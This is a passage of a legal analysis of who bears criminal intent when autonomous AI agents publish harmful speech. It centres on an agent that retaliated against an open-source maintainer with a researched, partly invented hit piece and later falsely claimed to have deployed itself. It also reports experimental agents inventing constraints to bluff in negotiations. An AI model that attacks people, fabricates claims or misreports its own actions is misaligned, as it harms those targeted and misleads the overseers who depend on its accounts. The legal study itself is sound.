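# Who bears criminal intent when an autonomous AI agent produces threatening or harmful speech

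## The people behind an agent and the mental states the law asks about

A prosecutor who charges someone over a threat or an incitement normally has to prove what that person intended, knew or chose to ignore, as well as what was said. Lawyers call this mental element *mens rea*. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as posting or sending messages, without a person approving each one, and it can publish a message that no human wrote, read or expected. It is then hard to establish whether the person who started the agent, the person who built its software or anyone at the company that trained its model had the state of mind that the offence requires. Courts have ruled on little of this so far, and mostly in civil cases.

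### The MJ Rathbun incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library for the Python programming language. The library is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers review code that strangers propose, and they accept new code only if a human takes part and can show that they understand the change. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as "MJ Rathbun", proposed a small speed improvement. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the task was labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh, who had written up the task as practice for new programmers, closed the proposal.

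MJ Rathbun was an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. It responded with an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how the agent went through his record of contributions, searched the wider internet for personal information, used what it found to accuse him of hypocrisy, and presented invented details as fact. The agent's article attributed his decision to prejudice and insecurity ("He tried to protect his little fiefdom"). A second post listed lessons learned, including "Research is weaponizable". The extracts that Shambaugh reproduced contain no threat of violence, and whether the article was defamatory is a separate legal question. The agent later apologised, then continued proposing code to other projects.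 About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

Six days after the article appeared, the agent's deployer (the person who configures an agent, gives it accounts and tools, and sets it running) came forward anonymously. The deployer could post to the agent's blog, which suggests a real connection with it, but the rest of the account is unverified. According to Shambaugh, the deployer wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment". The deployer put OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, told the agent to find and fix bugs, and had it schedule its own reminders to check for replies. The deployer also told it to blog often, so that the blog would serve as a way to follow its work.

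After that, the deployer supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the deployer usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denies ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up. When the agent reported the bad reaction, the deployer told it to act more professionally. The deployer's apology to Shambaugh, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

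The deployer also published the agent's SOUL.md, the plain text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the line "Champion Free Speech". It also says, under the heading "Don't stand down", "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." Its limits are "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The file identifies no target and contains no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh found no trace of jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get a model past its safety training.

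It is also unclear who wrote all of SOUL.md. An OpenClaw agent can edit its own SOUL.md, and the default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." The deployer says they do not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added. A deployer who typed those lines had more reason to expect a quarrelsome agent than one who never saw them, although the file did include an instruction for the agent to report any change.

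Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's hours from the account activity recorded by GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. MJ Rathbun worked at regular intervals day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. That pattern makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but it does not rule out a single instruction from the deployer, who could message the agent at any point. The agent said that its deployer gave corrective guidance only after the incident, but this does little to settle the question because the agent also claimed in the same exchange to have deployed itself. The deployer kept the agent running for six more days after the article appeared and has not explained why.

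Shambaugh, the article's target, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without anyone instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives a 20% chance that the deployer directed the attack or watched it happen and approved, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He made these estimates without the agent's internal logs, and he lists evidence against the version he thinks most likely. For example, the deployer stayed silent for six days, and someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, though he suspects opportunistic outsiders. The case is hard if the agent acted without human direction or approval, but legally ordinary under the other two versions, because a human chose to attack him and used software to do it.

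### Who controlled what

Terms for the people around an agent vary. Shambaugh calls the person behind MJ Rathbun the "operator". Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, reserves "operator" for a company that both builds a model and offers it to the public, and uses "integrator" for a firm that puts someone else's model into its own service. It is easier to classify the parties by what they do, which gives four roles: developer, deployer, user and agent.

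A developer trains the model or builds the agent software, and MJ Rathbun had several. OpenClaw's programmers wrote the framework and the default SOUL.md, which invites the agent to edit that file. They did not control the result, since, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and keeps all its data there, with no central server. Shambaugh concludes that no central actor can shut such agents down. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adds that OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, no designated owner and a licence that disclaims liability. The companies that trained the underlying models could refuse requests when they served the models from their own computers. But the deployer switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was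 doing.

The deployer controlled far more: the accounts, the blog, the instruction to fill it with posts, at least the starting text of the personality file, and the ability to shut the agent down. The deployer also gave up the chance to read each post before publication.

A user is a person who types requests to an AI system that someone else deploys. When a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. According to Just Security, a user who asks a chatbot for help with a crime presents no new puzzle, because the usual analysis of that person's act and intent applies. MJ Rathbun had no user separate from its deployer, so no third party's intention could explain the article.

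That leaves the agent, which picked the target, did the research, wrote the text and published it. According to the deployer, no human did any of those things. Courts still look for a person, however. In early August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking statute a person does the "accessing", not the agentic tool. Techdirt remarked that the challenge is working out which person.

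Prosecutors have faced that choice with other machines. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The comparison with MJ Rathbun's deployer is limited, because a backup driver's job is to watch the road, and it is much less clear that the deployer had any duty to monitor the blog.

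### The act and the state of mind

To convict someone of a crime, the prosecution must normally prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. The standard American definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is not itself law, but many states drew on it when they rewrote their criminal laws.

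Under the Code, an act is a bodily movement, and a person is guilty of an offence only if their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. MJ Rathbun's deployer performed voluntary acts such as installing software and typing messages but, if the account is true, did not write the article. A prosecutor would therefore first need a legal basis for connecting the deployer's acts to the agent's words.

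In the six days afterwards, the deployer knew of the hostile reaction, but leaving an article online is a failure to act. The Code allows liability based solely on a failure to act only if the law defining the offence expressly says so or another law imposes a duty to act. A prosecutor might reply that keeping an agent running and sending it messages is conduct. Even so, what the deployer learned after publication cannot count as knowledge held at the time of publication.

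The Code ranks mental states in four levels. Suppose a dog bites a visitor. Its owner acted *purposely* if the bite was his conscious object, as when he set the dog on the visitor because he wanted the visitor hurt. He acted *knowingly* if he was aware that a bite was practically certain, even if he had another aim and regretted the bite. For example, he may have opened the gate only to give the dog a run, but saw the visitor on the path and understood that the dog would bite.

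He acted *recklessly* if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, for example if he remembered that the dog had bitten guests before but let it loose at a party anyway, hoping it wouldn't bite anyone. He was *negligent* if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't, for example if the dog had been snapping at people for months and he thought it was playing. In both cases the Code requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, so a momentary lapse of attention isn't enough for a crime, though it might be enough for a lawsuit.

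Strict liability requires no culpable state of mind, not even carelessness. Under a strict liability statute, the owner is responsible when the lead snaps, even if he trained the dog, kept it on a sound lead and had no warning. The Code calls this "absolute liability" and limits it mainly to minor offences it classes as violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

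Proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecution must show at least recklessness. The prosecution must also prove the required mental state separately for each material element of the offence. This matters for speech because a person can run a blog on purpose while having no idea that a particular post on it is false or frightening.

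For agents, most of the argument is about the difference between recklessness and negligence, which is whether the person was aware of the risk. The risk itself can be identical. If two deployers set up the same agent with the same file, only the one who had thought about what might go wrong would be reckless. This seems to reward deployers for not thinking about the risks. The Code limits that reward a little. When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, it is enough that the person is aware the fact is highly probable, unless they actually believe it does not exist. This rule covers someone who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, but not someone to whom the possibility never occurred. Nobody has established the facts that would show which of these describes MJ Rathbun's deployer.

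Awareness of a risk is easier to prove when other people have warned the defendant about it. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security recounts, two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. Marjorie Knoller, one of the owners, had heard repeated warnings about them. In about 30 earlier incidents, the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that implied malice, the mental element for second-degree murder there, requires awareness of endangering another person's life. California's homicide law does not follow the Code's ranking of mental states exactly, but specific warnings about an animal that its owner heard and ignored are the kind of evidence that moves a case from negligence towards recklessness.

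A dog is an imperfect comparison for an agent that writes, because a person can pass on words without reading them. In a footnote to *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, the U.S. Supreme Court said that someone who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that it holds a threatening letter "cannot be liable for the communication". The Court treated awareness of the contents as separate from awareness that they are threatening, and said everyone agreed that the first is required. MJ Rathbun's deployer, like the courier, had not read the text. Unlike a courier, though, the deployer chose the writer, gave it instructions on temperament and asked it to write often.

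### Criminal and civil liability

A professor of computer science, one of the 27 AI professionals whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed, also used the example of a dog: "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the ..." You would sue the owner, but that is a matter of civil law, and whether the owner can be prosecuted is a separate question.

In a civil case, the injured person asks for compensation or an order that the defendant stop. In a criminal case, the state asks for punishment, which can mean prison and carries a public judgement of blame. Because the consequences are so severe, society typically reserves criminal punishment for people who deliberately did what the law forbids, with some exceptions, according to Just Security. The severity is also why criminal cases require stronger proof. A prosecutor has to prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant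 usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. If a court accepted Shambaugh's estimate of a 20% chance that the deployer directed the attack, that allegation would fail even in a civil case. If his estimate were 75%, a civil court could find for him, but a criminal court would still have to acquit.

Civil and criminal law also differ over what counts as fault. In *Elonis v. U.S.* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a conviction that rested solely on how a reasonable person would understand the defendant's posts. The Court called the reasonable-person standard "a familiar feature of civil liability in tort law" (the law of civil wrongs) and found it inconsistent with the conventional requirement for a crime, "awareness of some wrongdoing". A careless deployer might therefore owe damages without having committed an offence.

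Civil rulings are still useful evidence about criminal fault because judges in civil and criminal cases must both decide who controlled a system and what that person knew about it. For example, Just Security supports its reading of criminal aiding and abetting with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 civil case in which the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

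The inference from a civil case to a criminal one is stronger when the claimant loses. If a claimant cannot prove on the lower civil standard that a deployer was aware of a risk, a prosecutor with the same evidence will also fail to prove it on the higher criminal standard, though prosecutors can sometimes get better evidence, such as the identity of an anonymous deployer or the agent's logs. A claimant's win is weaker evidence because it may rest on ordinary carelessness, or on a rule that makes a business liable for its product regardless of what it knew, and neither establishes that anyone was aware of the danger.

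## Whether the agent itself can have criminal intent

If MJ Rathbun's deployer is telling the truth, no human decided to attack Shambaugh, and any intention behind the article would have to be the agent's. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch call an act a "hard AI crime" if an AI system carried it out without instructions from its makers or owners, and it would be criminal if a person did it with the required state of mind (mens rea). According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), they tentatively suggest that such a system could itself have mens rea.

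Whether an AI agent can have criminal intent also affects whether people can be convicted as its accomplices. Ashton points out that an accomplice's guilt normally depends on someone else having committed the crime. If the agent cannot commit a crime, a deployer who only encouraged it cannot be convicted as its accomplice.

### The argument from conduct

Courts cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. In the English murder case *R v Moloney*, the trial judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off", so they had to judge his intent from what he did and said. AI agents also pursue goals, make plans and change them when they meet obstacles. One argument is that if this kind of conduct proves purpose in a person, it should prove purpose in an agent.

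Some experimental evidence supports the claim about agents. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked files, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never replaced its objective with an easier one, even when it gave up, and it almost never repeated a command that had failed. It finished most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small fixes could not work and it had to start again with a different approach, sometimes in a different programming language.

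The second experiment is closer to harmful speech. Two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, one trying to keep the price down and the other trying to raise it. They reached a deal every time. Although nobody had told them to bluff, they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

These results show that an agent can stick to a goal and devise deceptive ways to reach it. They don't show an agent choosing a harmful goal for itself, because the researchers assigned the goal in both experiments. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, which is a reason to replicate the results.

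The claim about courts is weaker than it looks. A jury can treat conduct as evidence of intent because everyone accepts that human defendants have intentions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, both purpose and recklessness depend on what a person is conscious of. Whether an AI agent is conscious of anything is disputed, and more conduct of the same kind will not settle that dispute.

Gervais and Nay reply that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been a description of anyone's inner life. They note that contract law holds people to what their words reasonably conveyed, whatever they privately meant. Their account describes contract law well but fits criminal law less well. They partly concede this, calling crime the harder problem because intent there also has to justify blame and punishment. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, by contrast, treat AI programs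 as risky agents without intentions, which points towards objective standards of behaviour.

### Two definitions of machine intention

An agent's conduct can also mislead observers about what it is pursuing. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent appeared to be pursuing the coin, but when they put a coin directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was within reach.

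*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with this kind of test. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

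The formal version compares the policy the agent followed, π, with an alternative it could have followed, π̂. Let U be the agent's utility, a number for how well things turn out by its own lights, and let Y be the outcomes under test. The main condition is:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have left it]

In words, once Y is guaranteed, the agent expects to do at least as well by switching to the alternative. The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough, which excludes side effects such as Alice's car. The full version specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.

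Nobody can directly observe a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome already guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and switches policy only for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, one of its intentions was to get an ambulance to the user.

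The same test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make C-4, but the extra sentence more likely drew attention to what the text was about. It is hard to change one fact in a prompt without changing how a language model treats the rest of it, and a defence lawyer would raise the same objection to any test run for a trial.

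Ashton starts from legal sources instead. On his definition, an agent *directly* intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, could foresee causing it, and aimed at it. The agent also intends anything that has to happen on the way to that result. It *obliquely* intends a side effect if it considered the effect almost certain, or almost certain if its plan succeeded. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane for the insurance money and knows that the passengers will die if it explodes. Oblique intent roughly matches knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*. Ward and colleagues leave it out, so on their definition the bomber does not intend the deaths.

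Both approaches suggest experiments on the MJ Rathbun article. The first is to rerun the agent from the moment Shambaugh closed its proposal, but with a guarantee that matplotlib would accept the code whatever the agent did next. The second is to rerun it after telling it that the decision was final and that no article could change it. The second experiment follows an earlier test by Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, summarised by Ashton, in which an outcome counts as intended if the agent's best plan would change once that outcome became unobtainable. If the agent dropped the article in both reruns, it probably published the original to get its code accepted. If it published in both, a better explanation would be the instruction to blog often, or the line in SOUL.md about pushing back.

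The reruns would need the agent's logs, the personality file as it stood that night and the same mix of models. Language models also vary from run to run, so the result would be a percentage of runs. The agent's own explanations are a poor substitute for this test. Its remark that "Research is weaponizable" sounds like a strategy, but it wrote that in a post after the attack. It also claimed to have deployed itself, which casts doubt on its other statements about its own actions.

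Even a clear result would answer only part of the legal question, because wanting to get code accepted is a motive, not a crime. A court would want to know whether the agent intended to harm Shambaugh's reputation. If the agent was trying to shame him into changing his mind, the harm was a means to that end, and both definitions count it as intended. If the agent was only filling its blog, the harm was a side effect, which Ward and colleagues would call unintended.

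Under Ashton's definition, a court could still find that the agent directly intended the harmful result, because the definition lets a court infer an aim whenever the agent had an alternative that was foreseeably less likely to cause the result, and the agent could have stayed silent. He argues that courts already make this inference when someone points a loaded gun and fires. Read literally, though, the definition would also treat a driver who takes a car out of the garage knowing that a crash is possible as intending the crash, which erases most of the difference between intention and recklessness. A court that adopted a formal definition would therefore decide much of the case by choosing which definition to use.

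### Prosecuting the agent

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed criminal liability for AI systems in a 2010 article, *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*. He set out three models:

- **Perpetration via another.** A programmer or user employs the AI system to commit an offence. The system is an innocent instrument and the human is the offender.
- **Natural and probable consequence.** The programmer or user did not plan the offence, but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable result of what they had the system do.
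- **Direct liability.** The AI system is itself guilty if it performs the prohibited act with the required mental element. Hallevy treats knowledge as taking in factual data and processing it, which machines can do.

The models can apply together, so convicting an agent would not automatically clear the people behind it. In the MJ Rathbun case, perpetration via another would fit only if the deployer had directed the attack. The natural-and-probable-consequence model would depend on how foreseeable a personal attack was from an agent instructed not to stand down. That model also applies only to offences that require no more than carelessness, or to people who were already planning another crime. Only direct liability covers a harmful act that no human wanted or should have foreseen, and it is by far the most disputed of the three.

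One objection is that an agent doesn't understand that what it does is wrong. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, say that a non-sentient computational system cannot have mens rea at all. Abbott and Sarch, as Ashton reports them, offer a partial answer, which is that culpability lies in showing too little regard for interests that the law protects. A system that has goals, gathers information, knows its legal duties and breaches them anyway could be said to do this. The law also doesn't usually excuse people who didn't know their conduct was illegal, so it would be odd to require that knowledge of a machine. But this reply depends on a system being able to "know" its duties and have "regard" for interests, which is the point in dispute. MJ Rathbun's apology shows that it could produce the right words about wrongdoing, but not whether it understood them.

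For speech offences, a more specific objection is that an agent cannot mean a threat. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that many language systems cannot mean anything by their output, because they imitate their training text without understanding it. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an essay by a group of Stanford researchers, argues that this objection is unlikely to settle the legal question, since the law already imposes consequences on companies and dangerous animals without first resolving what they mean or intend.

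That essay came out almost five years before the MJ Rathbun incident and described a very similar hypothetical case, in which your AI agent overhears you complaining about a coworker and, as your ally, ruins the coworker's reputation by posting lies on Twitter. The group suspected that society would sometimes want to hold the agent itself responsible, especially once it had adapted to its owner so much that nobody could trace its behaviour to either its design or its experience. The essay offers no survey or experiment to support this prediction. Ashton thinks only a rigorous survey of the public could show how much a machine's intent matters to people when they judge the harm it has done.

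Punishment is the harder problem for Hallevy. He suggested machine equivalents, such as deleting the software instead of execution and taking it out of service instead of prison. Gervais and Nay answer that nobody can punish, deter or shame an AI system in a morally meaningful way, and that an agent can reappear in another form. MJ Rathbun consisted of free software, rented models, a text file and some accounts. A court could order someone to delete all of it, but anyone with a copy of the file could restart the agent under another name the same afternoon. Deletion might still protect the public, but a court can order the destruction of a dangerous object without finding it guilty.

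Defenders of direct liability usually point to companies, which American courts have convicted of crimes since at least 1909 even though companies have no minds or bodies. Ashton takes this as a sign that intent need not belong to a single human, and adds that crows make tools and bee colonies deliberate over where to live. He also gives the obvious objection, that a company has intentions only because the humans in it do. This objection seems to deserve more weight than he gives it. When a court convicts a company, it attributes to the company the state of mind of people who work there, as Mukherjee and Chang note. A fine also costs the owners money, which gives them a reason to behave differently. An agent acting alone has no employees whose intent a court could attribute to it. If the agent has no money, a fine does nothing, and if the deployer pays, the court might as well have fined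 the deployer.

Animals are arguably the closer comparison, since they too pursue goals and adapt to obstacles while their owners bear the risk. Gervais and Nay see one important difference in that people design AI systems, so an agent's conduct may be traceable to someone's choices in a way that a dog's is not.

### Legal personality and the Delaware plan

Even a prosecutor who accepted all of Hallevy's reasoning could not charge the agent, because criminal statutes apply to persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are legally objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that expressly deny personhood to AI. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the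 idea.

This objection concerns current law, which legislatures can change. Alexander and colleagues distinguish natural persons, whom the law recognises because of what they are, from fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates to organise relations between people. A legislature could create a fictional person for an agent without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Mukherjee and Chang survey critics of this idea, who fear that developers and deployers would shift blame onto a fictional person that owns nothing and cannot be jailed.

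Delaware, the legal home of two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, is considering corporate personhood for firms that run autonomously. In July 2026 its officials announced a plan for such a firm, which would be called an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). An AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all within a supervised trial scheme (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). On October 26 James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). It was still only a proposed law in mid-November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

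The powers Stan lists belong to civil law and do not settle whether a prosecutor could charge an AIC. Federal law generally counts corporations as "persons", so corporate status might remove one obstacle, but it would not supply a guilty mind. Without a human employee whose intent a court could attribute to the firm, the prosecution would need a new rule that treated the agent's own processing as the company's state of mind, which would reopen the argument about machine intent. Punishing an AIC would be no easier. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports two researchers' warning that such companies could escape accountability this way.

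### Using the agent's behaviour as evidence about people

Two recent proposals analyse machine behaviour without treating the machine as guilty. In one, called Operational Agency, Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine three features of an AI system as evidence about the humans who shaped it: what the system pursues as evidence of their intent, what it can predict as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety design as evidence of how much care they took. A system built to get around copyright protection would point to a specific intent to infringe. An instruction to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences would suggest recklessness or negligence. The results go into a diagram of everyone involved, with weighted links that show how much each person contributed.

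In MJ Rathbun's case, a court would look at SOUL.md, the order to blog often, any logs in which the agent predicted how people would react, and the lack of review before publication. This evidence is worth collecting, but the agent may have written parts of SOUL.md itself, and those parts would not show what the deployer wanted.

The proposal also has a gap where criminal law most needs help. Mukherjee and Chang use a system's predictions to establish *constructive knowledge*, meaning what its developer ought to have known. This can support a finding of negligence but not of recklessness, because a warning in an unopened log doesn't prove that anyone was aware of the risk. Their five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law, and none is a prosecution. They also accept that some behaviour may not be traceable to any design choice. If a harm was unforeseeable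 and the safety design was sound, no one is at fault under their framework.

Gervais and Nay do not consider an AI system a legal person, but they think the law can still treat its conduct as intentional for particular purposes. They offer five factors for deciding when it should: how much initiative the system takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. MJ Rathbun showed a high degree of initiative and kept submitting code after the rejection. But Shambaugh did not rely on it for anything, and volunteer software maintenance is not among the sensitive settings Gervais and Nay list, such as finance, healthcare and services used by children. They expect that a system could meet the threshold in a lawsuit but not in a prosecution, and they consider this flexibility a strength.

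Their treatment of opacity shows why compensation disputes and criminal trials have to be kept separate. They would let courts draw adverse inferences, or accept less proof of the link between design and harm, when a defendant controls a system but cannot explain what it did. That may be fair in a compensation dispute, but in a criminal trial it would be hard to reconcile with the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt, since the missing explanation is often what the prosecution has to prove.

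For criminal liability, Gervais and Nay would disregard the agent's intent and ask whether a human consciously took an unjustifiable risk by deploying it. They would rely mainly on civil liability and regulation, with even this form of criminal liability as a backstop. Under their approach, MJ Rathbun's deployer could be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness, provided that some rule also attributed the agent's words to the deployer.

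## How an agent's words are attributed to people and companies

Criminal law has several rules for attributing one actor's words or acts to another, and each requires some mental state on the defendant's own part. MJ Rathbun's article contained no threat of violence, so a better test of these rules is a hypothetical in which the agent, with the same instructions and absent deployer, posts a criminal threat.

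### Using the agent as an instrument

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) uses a sixteenth-century English case to explain innocent agency, the rule that someone who gets a blameless person to carry out a crime is guilty as if they had done it themselves. John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, meaning to kill her. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. His wife was blameless because she did not know about the poison.

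It is debatable whether software can be an innocent agent in this sense. The *Model Penal Code* covers causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act, and an AI agent isn't a person. But a prosecutor could call the agent a tool, like a gun or a printing press, with the same result. A US federal statute also makes anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act punishable as if they had performed it.

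The rule makes up for the fact that the deployer didn't write the threat, but the deployer must still have the mental state that the offence would require of someone who typed it personally. A deployer who told the agent to frighten Shambaugh into accepting the code would meet that requirement, even if the agent chose every word. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, calls such cases "malicious interactions" and considers them less challenging because a human directed the system towards a crime.

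The doctrine of innocent agency doesn't apply if nobody intended the threat. Krook gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend the crime, the developer didn't foresee it, and the agent can't be a defendant. Krook cites the attack on Shambaugh as a real case of an agent exceeding its instructions in this way, and concludes that no one is liable in such cases, except perhaps a human helper who knew what was happening.

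That conclusion may not hold for offences that require only recklessness. Under the Code, a person who causes an innocent person to act needs only "the kind of culpability" that the offence requires. If recklessness is enough, a deployer who consciously ran the risk of a threat might be guilty of causing it. The prosecutor would still have to show that the deployer caused the threat, and the defence would argue that the agent's own choice of target and words broke the chain of causation.

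If the deployer's account is true, the innocent agency rule wouldn't make them guilty of an offence that requires intention. The words "you respond, dont ask me" are an instruction to reply, and nothing in them suggests that the deployer wanted the reply to frighten anyone. If the deployer in fact directed the attack, the rule would easily apply.

An agent can also reach a victim through a person it hires. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for errands. One agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. If the errand had been to deliver a sealed letter containing a threat, the hired person's guilt would depend on what they knew. Krook adds that a helper who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may count as knowing. The prosecution would have to prove that the deployer had the required mental state whether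 or not the agent used a messenger.

### Crimes that grow out of other crimes

Saunders's adviser, Archer, had helped him plan the poisoning. The court did not convict Archer over the child's death, because he had agreed only to the killing of the wife. Some American states would now go further under their doctrine of natural and probable consequences, which makes a person who intentionally helps with one crime also guilty of any further crime that was a foreseeable result of it. The prosecution must prove intention for the first crime, but only that a reasonable person would have foreseen the second.

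A person can therefore be guilty of a serious offence through something close to negligence, which is why the doctrine has many critics. The Code's drafters left it out, and California abolished it for murder in 2018. Krook relies on a related English rule when he writes that a user's liability for an agent's further crime depends on whether the user foresaw it as possible, citing *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985). The UK Supreme Court and the Privy Council abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). In England, foresight of the further crime is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that the defendant intended to assist it.

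The American doctrine was made for cases where one crime leads to another, such as when a deployer sets up an agent to run an investment fraud and the agent threatens a victim who is about to go to the police. MJ Rathbun's deployer told an agent to fix bugs and write a blog, which is legal, so there was no initial crime that could lead to a threat.

Even the fraudster could argue that the doctrine does not apply. It makes an accomplice liable for a second crime that someone else commits, and an agent that cannot have a guilty mind has arguably committed no crime. Hallevy's second model avoids this problem by applying the idea directly to programmers and users, but it is only a scholar's proposal.

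Just Security uses the same phrase more loosely. It reports that prosecutors, courts and juries often ask whether a harm was a natural and probable consequence of how someone designed or deployed a technology. This inquiry does not require an earlier crime. It is used to determine whether the defendant was reckless or wilfully blind, which depends on evidence of what the defendant knew.

### Failing to stop the agent

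James Miller was squatting in a house in Birmingham when he fell asleep with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, but did nothing to put it out and went back to sleep in another room. The house caught fire. In *R v Miller* (1983) the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, holding that someone who creates a danger by accident, and then becomes aware of it, must take the steps within their power to deal with it.

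Under *Miller*, the court examines the defendant's state of mind when they failed to act, so the prosecution can rely on what they knew by then. This matters for MJ Rathbun's deployer because anything they learned after publication would usually come too late. The prosecution must still show that the defendant had the mental state for the offence when they failed to act. For arson, that was intention or recklessness about damage to property.

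American law is less uniform. The Code requires a legal duty, and courts differ on whether creating a danger imposes one. Massachusetts's highest court accepted such a duty in 2002, in *Commonwealth v. Levesque*. Two people living in a disused warehouse had accidentally started a fire there and left without reporting it, and six firefighters died. The court allowed manslaughter charges to go ahead.

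The rule suits some agents well. If an agent emails a bomb threat to a school and its deployer reads the log five minutes later, the deployer can tell the school that the threat is false. If they stay silent while hundreds of children run for the exits, they have ignored a physical danger that they created and might be guilty of an offence based on the resulting injuries. An offence that consists only of sending the threat is different, because the agent sent it before the deployer knew.

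MJ Rathbun's deployer is protected in a similar way. The article was already published when the deployer heard about the reaction, and it endangered Shambaugh's reputation, whereas *Miller* and *Levesque* concerned fire. The deployer also took a small step by telling the agent to act more professionally. Their position would be far worse if the agent had made a threat, the deployer had read it, and the agent had then made another during the six days the deployer kept it running. A prosecutor could then treat the decision to keep running the agent as an act, and use the first threat to prove that the deployer was aware of the risk.

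### Looking to the programmer's mind

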